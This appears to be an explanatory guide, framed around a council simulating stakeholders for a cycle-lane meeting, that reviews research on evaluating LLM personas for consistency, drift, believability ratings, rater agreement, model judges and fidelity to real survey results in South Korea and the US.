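During the retest, the agent can still see its earlier answers, so the task should be easy. Kim, Im and colleagues made it harder by asking the ten questions in a new session. The score for Li and colleagues' personas fell from 0.98 to 0.82, and the score for Twin 2K 500 fell from 0.95 to 0.79. DeepPersona scored highest, at 0.92. Setting the temperature to 0 and shuffling the questions raised some scores and lowered others.

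The model probably makes up any details missing from a persona anew each time, as it does in a game of twenty questions. The council should therefore write the answers to basic questions into all six personas before the first run.

More detail may be necessary for a meeting about a single street. When the researchers questioned one agent from each group about a single subject, such as its job, some stopped giving useful answers, and others invented details and then contradicted them. The Character.ai agent's internal score fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the subject, while the Nemotron agent's never dropped below 0.88. One agent per group is too few to rank the groups. A full PICon interview cost between $0.54 and $1.59, so the council could test its six agents for less than $10.

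PICon would miss two problems that matter to the council. Its web searches may not cover a local bus route or a closed car park, so staff would have to check such claims against their own records. It also ignores changes in preferences, values and speaking style, reasonably, because real people hold views that seem to conflict. An agent could therefore oppose the cycle lane in its tenth answer and welcome it in its fortieth without lowering its score.

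### Characters that fade

Staying in character throughout a conversation is a separate matter from getting facts right. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied it using personas with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Psychologists already have a standard scale for ADHD, with one form for the person and another for an observer. The 12-item version is scored from 0 to 36, and higher scores mean stronger symptoms.

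Seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD, and also answered with no persona. Each model described a typical workday and filled in the self-report form. Three models then filled in the observer form from the description alone. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with the models'.

The first experiment repeated this in 3,473 separate conversations, with about 50 runs of each combination of model, persona and prompt wording. The second had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each with a neutral partner, and took scores at turns 6, 12 and 18.

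| Persona | Self-report, separate conversations | Observers, separate conversations | Self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Observers, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 |

The agents stayed consistent across separate conversations. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in both kinds of score. The model and the wording of the prompt explained some of the rest, leaving only about 7% unexplained.

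In long conversations, the self-reports stayed flat while the visible symptoms of the moderate and high personas faded. The size of the drop depended on the model. For the high persona, observers' scores fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking the council's agents at the end of the meeting who they were couldn't detect this fading, because the agents may have been reading their prompts back.

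Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the agents may have changed less than their scores did. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave symptoms less chance to appear. Each time observers rated an agent, they also rated all the text up to that point, and they may have judged longer texts differently.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed the second problem by having the judges rate each stretch of four turns separately. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Without correction, the observed score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns.

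So the fading isn't just a side effect of rating longer texts. It's harder to say how much of it is a fault, because neither study recorded real people with ADHD in conversations of the same length. A real student who has already described a distracted morning might also have less to say about it by turn 28.

### Reminding the agent who it is

Leins and colleagues compared several ways to slow the decline. Each added a message that only the agent could see, just before one of its replies.

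| Message | Final score out of 54 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Full persona again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that has changed | 18.9 | 87% |

In the last method, a separate model compared the agent's recent behaviour with its behaviour in the first four turns, then wrote an instruction to correct the difference. Part of this method's advantage comes from its design, because the model received the agent's scores on each item of the ADHD scale, the same scale the researchers used to measure success. The method also steered the agent back to its starting level, whether or not that level was realistic.

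Sending an agent a reminder or its full persona only after it showed signs of drift worked no better overall than sending it on a fixed schedule. The council could therefore skip monitoring and repeat each persona every few turns, which would slow the drift but not stop it.

When a persona fades, the model seems to return to its ordinary manner. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The characters' personality scores moved away from their intended values and towards those of the same model with no persona. They moved further when users asked for help with tasks such as travel plans than when users interviewed the character about itself. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the persona description was still in the input.

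A planning meeting may be more like a task than an interview. If the shop owner and the cycling parent both drift into the same helpful-assistant persona, they may seem to agree only because they have lost their characters. Telling them to argue may not help, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which instructions to debate made personas less stable.

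### Steady and wrong

The ADHD personas were invented, so nobody could check their scores against a particular patient's. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) could make that check in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* because they used five published case histories of women with eating disorders, whose scores on a standard questionnaire were known. They left the scores out of the prompts.

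The simulated patients were consistent across repeats. For five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% of their average, and about 30% of the items got the same score in all 50 runs. But every model made the patients too ill, by an average of 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The mildest case had a real score of 2.64, but her simulated scores ranged from 4.08 to 5.37 across the models. For the most severe case, whose real score was 5.25, the simulated scores were within 0.43 points.

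The models' answers about dieting reflected the details of each case, but their scores for worries about weight and body shape were nearly the maximum for every patient. Fuller case histories barely changed the scores. The models did not exaggerate everything, since a healthy persona scored close to zero. Haase and colleagues call the problem a "missing middle". If the same happens with opinions, the council's model may play a furious trader well but a mildly worried one badly.

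Over nine exchanges, self-reported severity rose slightly in four of the five models tested, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, which took it further from the real scores. Long conversations can therefore shift severity in either direction, since agents in the ADHD study became milder.

Simulated surveys also produce consistent errors. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, once with people and repeatedly with synthetic respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, reports the results for 123 survey variables.

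| How the respondents were produced | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| All at once, from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| One after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample from them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

By this measure, the best synthetic samples were almost as repeatable as human ones. They agreed much less well with the human answers, and average agreement was below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic methods. Better methods of generating synthetic respondents greatly improved repeatability but improved agreement with human answers much less. Jahn and colleagues also found that demographics and broad preferences repeated well, while opinions of products and the relationships between answers were less stable.

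Running a simulation many times therefore can't reveal an error that every run shares.

### Twenty-four personas on the same street

An agent can also be consistent because its persona has little effect on its answers. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026), 1,200 agents rated 50 photographs, mostly of outdoor urban scenes, from negative (−2) to positive (2). Fifty agents played each of 24 personas, which covered every combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities. All the agents ran on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL 8B.

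On average, 87% of agents with the same persona gave a photograph the same rating. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the agents had identical prompts and the temperature was only 0.1.

Agents with different personas also gave similar ratings, with the persona accounting for less than 1% of the variation. The average rating was −0.32 for low-income agents and −0.04 for high-income agents, −0.23 for conservatives and −0.13 for progressives, and −0.18 for both men and women. The personas made the ratings more extreme. Agents with personas chose the two end points of the scale 78% of the time, compared with 65% to 66% for the same model with no persona and 35% for people.

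The model also matched people's usual ratings at least as well without a persona as with one on every version of the task. On the full five-point scale, it scored 0.43 without a persona and 0.31 with personas, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The human benchmark was the most common rating among five annotators, so the test can't show whether a low-income persona matched low-income viewers.

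The personas had more influence on what the agents wrote. A follow-up paper, *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), compared the agents' captions with the reasons they gave for their ratings, and repeated the exercise with a second model, Gemma4. Captions were similar across personas, but the reasons differed more, especially between rich and poor personas.

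A planner who read those reasons could easily overestimate how much the agents disagreed. The council can check for this by prompting its model to rate the cycle lane with no persona, then comparing that rating with the private ratings of all six agents. If the seven ratings are close together, the agents are probably giving the model's default rating with differently worded reasons.

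## Asking people to rate the agents

An agent can stay consistent through a whole meeting and still not sound like a real person who parks on the street. To check whether it sounds real, the council's staff can show people what it said and ask them to score or rank it. These scores and rankings are called human ratings, and they mostly measure believability. They depend heavily on who the raters are, what they read and what they compare it with.

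### Choosing the raters and the material

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, can rate hundreds of remarks in a day. They can judge whether a remark is clear and fits the persona, but few of them will have met a trader from this street, so they can't judge whether local traders talk that way. Experts help only if they know the right subject. A linguist will notice odd phrasing and a transport planner will notice a wrong lane width, but neither necessarily knows what a wheelchair user would think of two bays round the corner. Members of the council's access panel do know, but they also have a stake in the outcome and may find an agent more believable when they agree with it.

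In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) had 37 people talk to a program that simulates a child being bullied at school and is used to train helpline volunteers. They recruited adults with degrees to match the volunteers who would use it. These participants can judge how the program would seem to a trainee, but experienced counsellors would be better judges of whether it writes like a bullied child.

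Raters can read single remarks, read a whole transcript or take part in the discussion. Raters who see only single remarks can't notice repetition, and the shop owner's fourth complaint about thin margins looks reasonable by itself. Those who read the whole transcript can notice it, but one lively speaker may raise the scores they give the others. Raters who take part can see how an agent handles an awkward question, but each has a different conversation, so their scores are harder to compare.

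The staff also have to choose between scores and rankings. A ranking, like the 2023 one by 100 people, forces raters to separate agents they might all have scored 4 out of 5, but the top-ranked agent may still be poor. Scores show how good raters think an agent is, unless raters give nearly every agent top marks.

Mixing human remarks in with the agents' gives the scores a baseline. For the council, the best baseline would be remarks that real traders and residents made at an earlier meeting, cut to the same length and with names removed. Remarks that a colleague wrote while pretending to be a trader are a weaker baseline, because they only compare the agent with another imitation.

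### The questionnaires

More than 100 researchers spent several years developing the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ), a shared instrument for evaluating chatbots, virtual characters and social robots. They began with 131 items, which 532 crowd workers used to rate people's interactions with 14 agents. Statistical analysis reduced these to 90 items covering 19 constructs, or qualities (*The artificial-social-agent questionnaire*). *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends the 90-item form for a full evaluation and a 24-item form for a quick profile. Raters answer each item on a scale from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree).

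Two of the ASAQ's scales, human-like behaviour (how far the agent behaves as a person would) and natural behaviour, are directly relevant to believability. Al Owayyed and colleagues used both to compare two versions of their virtual child, one that chose its replies by fixed rules and one that also used a small language model, Llama 3.2.

| Scale (−3 to 3) | Fixed rules | With language model |
|---|---|---|
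| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 |

The language model probably made the child more human-like, but the difference in natural behaviour could be due to chance. Even the better version scored less than one point above neutral, which readers could not tell from the improvement alone.

An overall ASAQ score is less suitable for simulated stakeholders. The short form has 24 answers, which add up to a total between −72 and 72. The better child scored 11, higher than only about a quarter of the 29 agents in a reference set. Al Owayyed and colleagues point out that most of those agents are assistants, whereas a distressed child who doesn't know what to do will get low marks for performance. A simulated trader who misreads the plan and refuses to compromise could lose points in the same way, yet be a better likeness because of it. The council would do better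 to pick the scales it needs. In *Enhancing Supermarket Robot Interaction*, Nandkumar and Peternel (2024) did this, using 13 of the 19 constructs to compare two shopping chatbots. If the council wants reference scores, *Establishing reference points for artificial social agent evaluation* (Fitrianie, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer set.

Bosse and Zwanenburg's believability scale is a quicker check, with only four statements. In a version adapted for a computer game, the first two statements are that the agent behaved like a human and that it reacted naturally. The third is "The agent reacted to my input," and the last is "The agent did not care about the scenario."

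Agreement with the last statement lowers the agent's score. This makes sense for a game character, but a real delivery driver may not care about the cycle lane at all, and an agent that played him accurately would score worse. The third statement is more useful to the council because it measures whether the agent answers what people say to it.

None of these questions asks whether the agent holds the views of the person it stands for.

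### Ratings with and without real people

*CHORUS* (Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online discussion about extreme weather on DELIBERATE, a platform where citizens discuss policy. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part for 20 minutes: four casual users, three advocates, two sceptics and an expert. Thirty experts then rated the discussion from 1 to 5 on three questions, giving averages of 4.6 for how convincingly the posts resembled real participation, 4.1 for the discussion's coherence and naturalness, and 4.3 for whether the platform's software could draw interpretable results from it.

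These scores are high but hard to interpret. All 30 experts were involved in the DELIBERATE project, as software testers, linguists or AI researchers, so they were not independent of the platform. They did not rate a real discussion for comparison, and real citizens' posts might have scored higher or lower. The question about coherence also covered argument, diversity of views and patterns of interaction, so a rater who found the posts well argued but too similar had to give a single score. Koursaris and colleagues take the 4.6 as a sign that the posts were hard to tell from genuine ones, although nobody tried to tell them apart. They also propose using the simulated posts to demonstrate the platform and test its software, and the ratings give reasonable support to that narrower use.

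In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), by Seo, Jang and colleagues, the raters could compare the agents with people, because they had just spent an hour in discussion with both. The raters were 45 science and engineering students who, in groups of three, discussed a contact lens that records important moments in its wearer's day. Three agents running on GPT-4o joined each of the 15 groups. One played a social welfare student who worried about people being left out, another a philosophy student who argued from duties, and the third an engineering student who cared about what was practical.

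Afterwards, each student privately rated the two other students and the three agents on a four-point scale. Four items, such as "Actively engaged in the discussion," covered general contribution. Two items, including "Offered creative or unexpected ideas during the discussion," covered diversity. Two more covered influence on the rater's own thinking.

| Who was rated | Contribution | Diversity | Influence |
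|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 3.31 | 3.06 | 3.18 |
| Social welfare agent | 2.99 | 2.28 | 2.78 |
| Philosophy agent | 3.03 | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Engineering agent | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.71 |

The students scored significantly higher than every agent on all three measures, and the agents did not differ significantly from one another. The gap was widest for diversity, even though the researchers had designed the agents to add perspectives that a group of engineers would lack.

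In interviews, the students said the agents were too agreeable. An agent would reject a flat statement that engineers needn't care about ethics, but would accept almost anything milder, whatever its persona. The students also wanted to hear the reasoning behind the agents' ideas. That complaint may be partly due to the 150-character limit on messages, which Seo and colleagues set after people in trial sessions found long messages tiring.

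Knowing which participants were AI affected how the students judged them. One student trusted the social welfare agent less after it suggested putting an LED in the lens, but said a human social welfare major would have had a good excuse for the same suggestion, not being an engineer. The agents' lower scores therefore reflect both what they did and what students expect of AI, and politeness towards classmates may have widened the gap between human and AI scores. A council that wants to compare the remarks themselves should hide who made them.

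An agent with a low rating can still be useful. The social welfare agent had raised the needs of marginalised people so often that one student kept wondering whether it would be satisfied with a proposed solution. If the council wants to be reminded of neglected objections, an agent like that may be worth having even if nobody finds it original.

Researchers can also compare the content of simulated and real discussions without asking for scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Focus Agent* using ChatGPT, when GPT-4 cost 20 times as much. Twenty-three people in five focus groups discussed screen time and their wellbeing. The researchers used the participants' recorded introductions to set up agents for simulated groups on the same topic, then labelled each distinct opinion in the transcripts.

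The real groups produced 39 kinds of opinion and the simulated groups 47, and the agents covered most of what the people had said. But the agents repeated the same common opinions from one group to the next and eventually added no new ones, while each additional group of people still did. A rater who read only one simulated session could not have noticed this, because the repetition appeared only across sessions. The exact totals matter less than this pattern, because the lead researcher did the first round of labelling and one human session had to be reconstructed from notes after a recording fault.

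### Telling generated personas from human-written ones

Raters can also judge the persona before it says anything. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in human-computer interaction to write one persona each without AI, and had GPT-4o generate another ten. The researchers corrected the spelling in the human-written personas, since mistakes might have revealed that people wrote them. Fifty-four people recruited online then read all 20 in random order and rated 15 statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

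Two of the statements concerned who had written the persona. Most of the others came from existing scales for personas:

| Quality | Statement |
|---|---|
| Believability | "The persona appears realistic." |
| Stereotype | "The persona appears stereotypical." |
| Positivity | "The person is depicted in a positive light." |
| Consistency | "The persona is consistent." |
| Likability | "I could be friends with this persona." |

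On average, the raters could tell the generated personas from the human-written ones, though they made many mistakes. Their ratings showed no sign of a difference in believability, and they found both kinds about equally relatable and likable. They rated the generated personas as clearer, more consistent, more positive and more useful to a designer, but also as more stereotypical. If Lazik and colleagues had asked only about believability, they would have missed these differences.

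The believability score did not show that GPT-4o's personas were less varied than the human-written ones. The human-written personas were aged 10 to 72 and included a firefighter, a gardener, a school pupil and several retired people. GPT-4o's were all between 27 and 50 and worked in technology, business or management. Each was plausible alone, but a council that used the ten to simulate its residents would leave out pensioners, children and manual workers.

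The human-written personas weren't representative of the public either. Seven of the ten were men, and half the specialists who wrote them had never written a persona before. The study therefore compares two ways of inventing personas and can't show which produced personas closer to real people.

The raters' comments show that their clues were unreliable. One person took grammatical errors as proof of a human author, and another took them as proof of AI. One rater believed a human had written Nancy Jackson, a generated character, because her love of travel and cultural diversity seemed too personal for a machine.

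### Working out whether the raters agree

Suppose two members of the public read 40 remarks from the simulated cycle-lane meeting and mark each one as believable or not. If they disagree about most of the remarks, their average score means little.

| | Second rater: believable | Second rater: not believable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: believable | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| First rater: not believable | 4 | 6 | 10 |
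| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 24 + 6 = 30 remarks out of 40, or 75%. But both of them say "believable" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they marked the remarks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first rater says "believable" for 75% of the remarks and the second for 70%. By chance, both would say "believable" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of remarks and "not believable" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so *p*ₑ is 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which means the raters reached a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common convention this is only "fair", and the staff should talk to both raters about the ten remarks they disagreed on before reporting an average.

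Kappa can also be low when raters hardly ever disagree. If both had called 36 of 40 remarks believable and each had rejected two that the other accepted, they would agree on 90% of the remarks. But chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero, and the raters would have shown no ability to pick out the same bad remarks.

Al Owayyed and colleagues had a similar problem before their main experiment. Four people rated 24 of the virtual child's replies from 1 to 7 on statements such as "This response makes sense," without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The human-written replies averaged 6.28 and the model's 6.30, but agreement between the raters was low. Since most scores were close to the maximum, there was little variation for the raters to agree on. The averages show that both kinds of reply made sense, which is easy for a current model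 to achieve.

Studies with more than two raters or with graded scores often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and equals 1 when the raters agree perfectly. Two of Lazik's colleagues reached an alpha of 0.95 when they coded the generated personas, and they judged all of them stereotypical.

Raters can agree strongly and still be wrong, since they may all share the same stereotype. Weak agreement can show the staff where groups judge an agent differently. For example, traders may reject a remark by the shop owner's agent that cyclists find natural, and the average rating would hide that difference.

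### Why believable agents can still be wrong

Raters can judge how well an agent expresses a view, but usually not whether anyone holds it. They may easily accept a clear, well-organised objection to the cycle lane, whereas a real trader might ramble, contradict himself and complain about something unrelated, such as bin collection. The rating scales can make this worse because clarity and consistency both raise a persona's score, and GPT-4o's personas were rated higher on both.

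Stereotypes are harder to deal with, because raters object only to the ones they recognise. In the study by Lazik and colleagues, some raters marked down a persona of a young IT worker who built computers because they found it clichéd. Another rater praised a persona named Anne because her refusal to use a smartphone was "consistent with people of older age." That rater correctly guessed that a person had written Anne, but based the guess on a generalisation about old people. An agent simulating the council's older resident could win the same approval by objecting strongly to phone parking, even if most pensioners on the street pay by phone.

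Even a rater who knows the community can't know what an absent person would have said. A shop owner can say that she would never make a particular remark, but the agent may represent the café owner next door. She can point out factual mistakes, such as a delivery time that no supplier uses, and she can give her own opinion, which is often more useful to the council than her rating.

Rating remarks one at a time also can't show whether the overall balance of opinion is wrong. Suppose the staff simulate ten traders and all ten oppose the cycle lane. Raters may find each one believable, because plenty of real traders oppose cycle lanes. But if four in ten traders on this street support the lane, the simulation is badly wrong, even though raters should accept every remark in it.

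Ratings are more useful for finding an agent's faults than for certifying that it is believable. The staff could ask members of the access panel to mark anything the simulated wheelchair user says that no real wheelchair user would say, and to explain why. Even one convincing explanation gives the staff something to correct, while an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 does not.

### Language models as judges

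Human raters cost money and get tired, so researchers increasingly have language models do the rating. A model judge gets the transcript and a scoring guide and returns a number for each remark, which can work well. In *Sentipolis* (2026), by Fu, Chen and colleagues, three models scored the believability of agents in a simulated town from 0 to 10, and graduate-level linguists scored a sample with the same guide. Agreement on believability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 among the linguists and 0.73 between them and one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

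Fu and colleagues used models from three companies as judges because earlier research had found that models can favour their own writing. The judges mostly ranked the agents in the same order but disagreed about how far apart they were. Giving agents on GPT-5.2 a lasting emotional state raised their believability scores by 85% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 82% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 35% with GPT-5.1. A study with only one judge could have reported any of these figures. GPT-5.1 did not obviously favour its successor, since it gave the GPT-5.2 agents a slightly lower final score than either of the other judges did.

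Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol rated its own work much higher than two other models did. GPT-6-sol had written 35 debates on Korean policy questions, with 630 turns in all. It then scored the justification in each turn, as did Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0 for no reason to 3 for several reasons or a sophisticated one. GPT-6-sol's scores averaged 2.75, while those of the other two models averaged 1.95, so Jang and colleagues left GPT-6-sol's scores out of their main results.

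The gap could reflect a bias towards its own output, or GPT-6-sol may score justification generously whoever wrote the text. To separate the two explanations, GPT-6-sol would also have to score debates by other models, and those models would have to score each other's. On appeals to the common good, GPT-6-sol's scores were close to Gemini's (1.42 against 1.50 in the first round of debate, and 1.48 against 1.43 in the last), so it didn't inflate every score. Under either explanation, a council that used the same model to run and grade its meeting could easily get a flattering result.

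Using other companies' models avoids that problem but doesn't show that the scores are right. Two of the Korean researchers scored 105 of the turns without seeing the models' scores. The table gives agreement on those turns as weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

| Quality | Claude and Gemini | The two people |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.49 | 0.24 |
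| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Replying to others' points | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The two models agreed with each other more than the two people did on every quality. The models may have applied the guide more carefully, or they may have had similar habits. Both pairs agreed well only on respect, so it is the safest of the four qualities to report. High scores are also weak evidence that a discussion had any effect, since debates in which no agent changed sides scored about as well as the others, or better, on most measures.

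Model judges are likely to be more dependable on narrower questions, such as those about agenda items and votes in *Point of Order*, where GPT-5 usually agreed with human annotators. The council could reasonably have a model check whether anyone answered the wheelchair user's question about ramps. A model's rating of how well the officer justified the lane would probably be less dependable. The two Korean researchers' average scores for justification were 1.36 and 2.39, so a model judge could agree perfectly with one careful reader and be a full point away from another.

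## Comparing the agents' answers with a real community's

The council cannot use ratings or repeated runs to find out what share of traders support the cycle lane. To test fidelity, its staff have to ask the agents and a sample of real people the same question, then measure how much the answers differ. They can measure this difference in several ways, and agents that look accurate on one measure can look useless on another.

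### Four measures of fidelity

In South Korea, a presidential committee surveyed people aged 20 to 49 about policies to raise the birth rate. Jang and colleagues turned one of the survey questions into a choice between two positions: the government should put more money into childcare services, or it should improve teaching so that parents spend less on private education. They asked their 640 personas, running on GPT-6-sol, to choose between them.

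| | Personas choosing childcare | People choosing childcare | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79% | 58% | 21 |
| Single | 60% | 62% | 2 |
| Married | 88% | 55% | 33 |

The average gap is the size of the difference in the top row, whether the personas' figure was too high or too low. With several questions, it is the mean of those sizes.

The subgroup gap is the same calculation done separately for each group. The personas' answers were almost exactly right for single people and badly wrong for married people. A council that looked only at the top row wouldn't know which residents' answers the simulation had got wrong.

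Direction is whether the agents correctly show which group is more in favour. Among real Koreans, support for childcare services was seven points higher among single people than among married people, but among the personas it was 28 points higher among married people. If a simulation made the same kind of error about the lane, a council using it to find likely opponents could send its staff to the wrong people.

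Spread is how much individuals within a group differ from one another. When a question has only two possible answers, the share of people choosing one also determines the spread, so testing spread separately requires a question with more options or a rating scale. Researchers then compare the standard deviations of the agents' and the community's answers, or how often two members of the same group answer identically.

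### Eight policy questions in South Korea

Jang and colleagues used eight questions, four from the committee's survey of 2,800 people and four from an environmental survey of 3,008. Each persona chose between two positions in private, and the software varied the order of the positions. The personas came from Nemotron, one of the collections that PICon tested, and each had an age, sex, education, region and written life story.

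| Position | Personas | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before economic growth | 90% | 68% | 22 |
| Use penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% | 11 |
| Prepare for floods and heat before changing energy sources | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| Develop solar and wind before recycling | 12% | 51% | 39 |
| Offer flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% | 39 |
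| Expand childcare before improving teaching | 79% | 58% | 21 |
| Give families tax cuts before cash | 11% | 56% | 45 |
| Relax income limits on home loans before reserving more homes for young families | 98% | 53% | 45 |

The gaps add up to 249 points over eight questions, an average of about 31, which is the figure Jang and colleagues report. This average ignores the direction of each error. The personas' figures were too low on three questions and too high on five, so if the errors could cancel, the average would be only 7 points.

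Thirty-one points is a very large error for these questions. Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most of them, so someone who knew nothing about Korea and answered "50%" every time would have missed by 9 points on average. The personas did worse because they mostly agreed with one another on questions that divide the public.

Within demographic groups, the average gap was 29 points, and no group's gap fell below 21. The personas matched the direction of differences between groups no better than chance. In Jang and colleagues' 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, the personas matched the real direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Many of the real differences were small, and sampling error could have reversed some of those. But the personas did no better on the 39 comparisons where people differed by more than five points, matching 14 and reversing 19.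 They also showed differences where the real groups barely differed. For example, 57% of men and 56% of women favoured tax cuts, compared with 19% of male personas and 3% of female personas.

To measure spread, the researchers used the original environmental questionnaire, in which people picked a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, depending on the question, while two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time. If the council's simulated pensioners behaved like this, the staff would learn little more from interviewing ten of them than from interviewing two or three.

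### How much the persona contributed

Jang and colleagues then removed the persona a piece at a time.

| What the model knew about the respondent | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| A South Korean citizen | 39 |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 |
| Those four facts and a life story | 31 |

Four demographic facts account for nearly all the improvement. Adding life stories changed the answers, but not reliably for the better. With demographics alone, 76% of personas put solar and wind before recycling. With the stories added, 12% did. The real figure was 51%, so the stories turned a 25-point overestimate into a 39-point underestimate.

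The housing question shows why a single close match proves little. With no persona, the model chose the first position 49% of the time, four points from the human figure and far closer than it came with personas. The model had no information about the respondent, so the match can't have come from knowledge of how Koreans divide on home loans, and the model's answers and people's answers both just happened to fall near the middle.

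Real respondents never faced this forced choice between two positions, so the researchers also gave the personas the original questions and scored their answers as the surveys had scored people's. On the seven questions where they could compare the two formats, the gap was 31 points with the original format and 29 with the forced choice. Raising the temperature to 1 left the gap across the eight questions at 31 points. The answers of a set of 256 American personas differed from published survey results by 33 points. For example, 97% of those personas chose the first position on abortion, compared with 61% of Americans.

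Changing the model didn't solve the problem either, although it changed the answers a great deal. The average gap for the six models ranged from 23 points for DeepSeek-V4.1 to 31 for GPT-6-sol and the smaller GPT-6-luna. No model got the direction right in a majority of comparisons. On housing, where people divided 53 to 47, support for relaxing the loan limits among identical personas was 100% with GPT-6-luna and 16% with Qwen-3.8-flash.

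The researchers ran all six models with reasoning switched off, so a model that reasoned about each persona before answering might do better. They also had the agents debate these questions and compared other agents with a real deliberative poll, but those tests concern how opinions change.

### Polls of the American public

Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports a similar test that he and five colleagues ran at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used digital twins, agents that each copy a particular real person. The model received each person's profile information and answered survey questions as that person. The researchers then checked whether the twins' answers matched the results of high-quality opinion polls.

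They concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter on accuracy (Smith 2026, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

A model could produce both exaggerated differences between groups and near-universal answers by giving every member of a group that group's most common answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, simulated support would be 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. If 70% and 60% support it, simulated support would be 100% in both groups. GPT-4.1 came close to doing this when it had every Black persona vote for Kamala Harris.

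Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS that failed differently, pulling every party's supporters towards an even split. Its answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for the public as a whole. The overall error is smaller because making Democrats look less Democratic and Republicans less Republican produces errors that partly cancel, so the national total can still be about right. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its figures agree with academic work on the main point.

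Comparisons of this kind go back at least to 2024, when *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* compared ChatGPT's answers with the American National Election Studies. The overall averages looked very similar, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and the links between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of notes on this research, 48% of the estimated links were wrong, and many pointed in the opposite direction.

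Both kinds of distortion make it hard to correct a simulation with a simple rule, such as shrinking group differences on the assumption that agents always exaggerate them. That rule would have made the THESEUS results worse, and with the Korean personas, many of the differences would still have pointed the wrong way.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Simulations have done best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. Verasight found that THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. The language model's training text contains many polls about presidents, so the model may be reproducing those results instead of deriving an answer from the personas. It couldn't do that for a cycle lane on one shopping street, because no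 such polls exist.

Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Extra agents mostly repeat the model's mistakes, whereas each extra person in a real survey adds information about the population.

Agents may be least accurate about the groups that a council most needs to hear from. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes the company's first test, in which synthetic answers to frequently asked political questions were within four points overall. But the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

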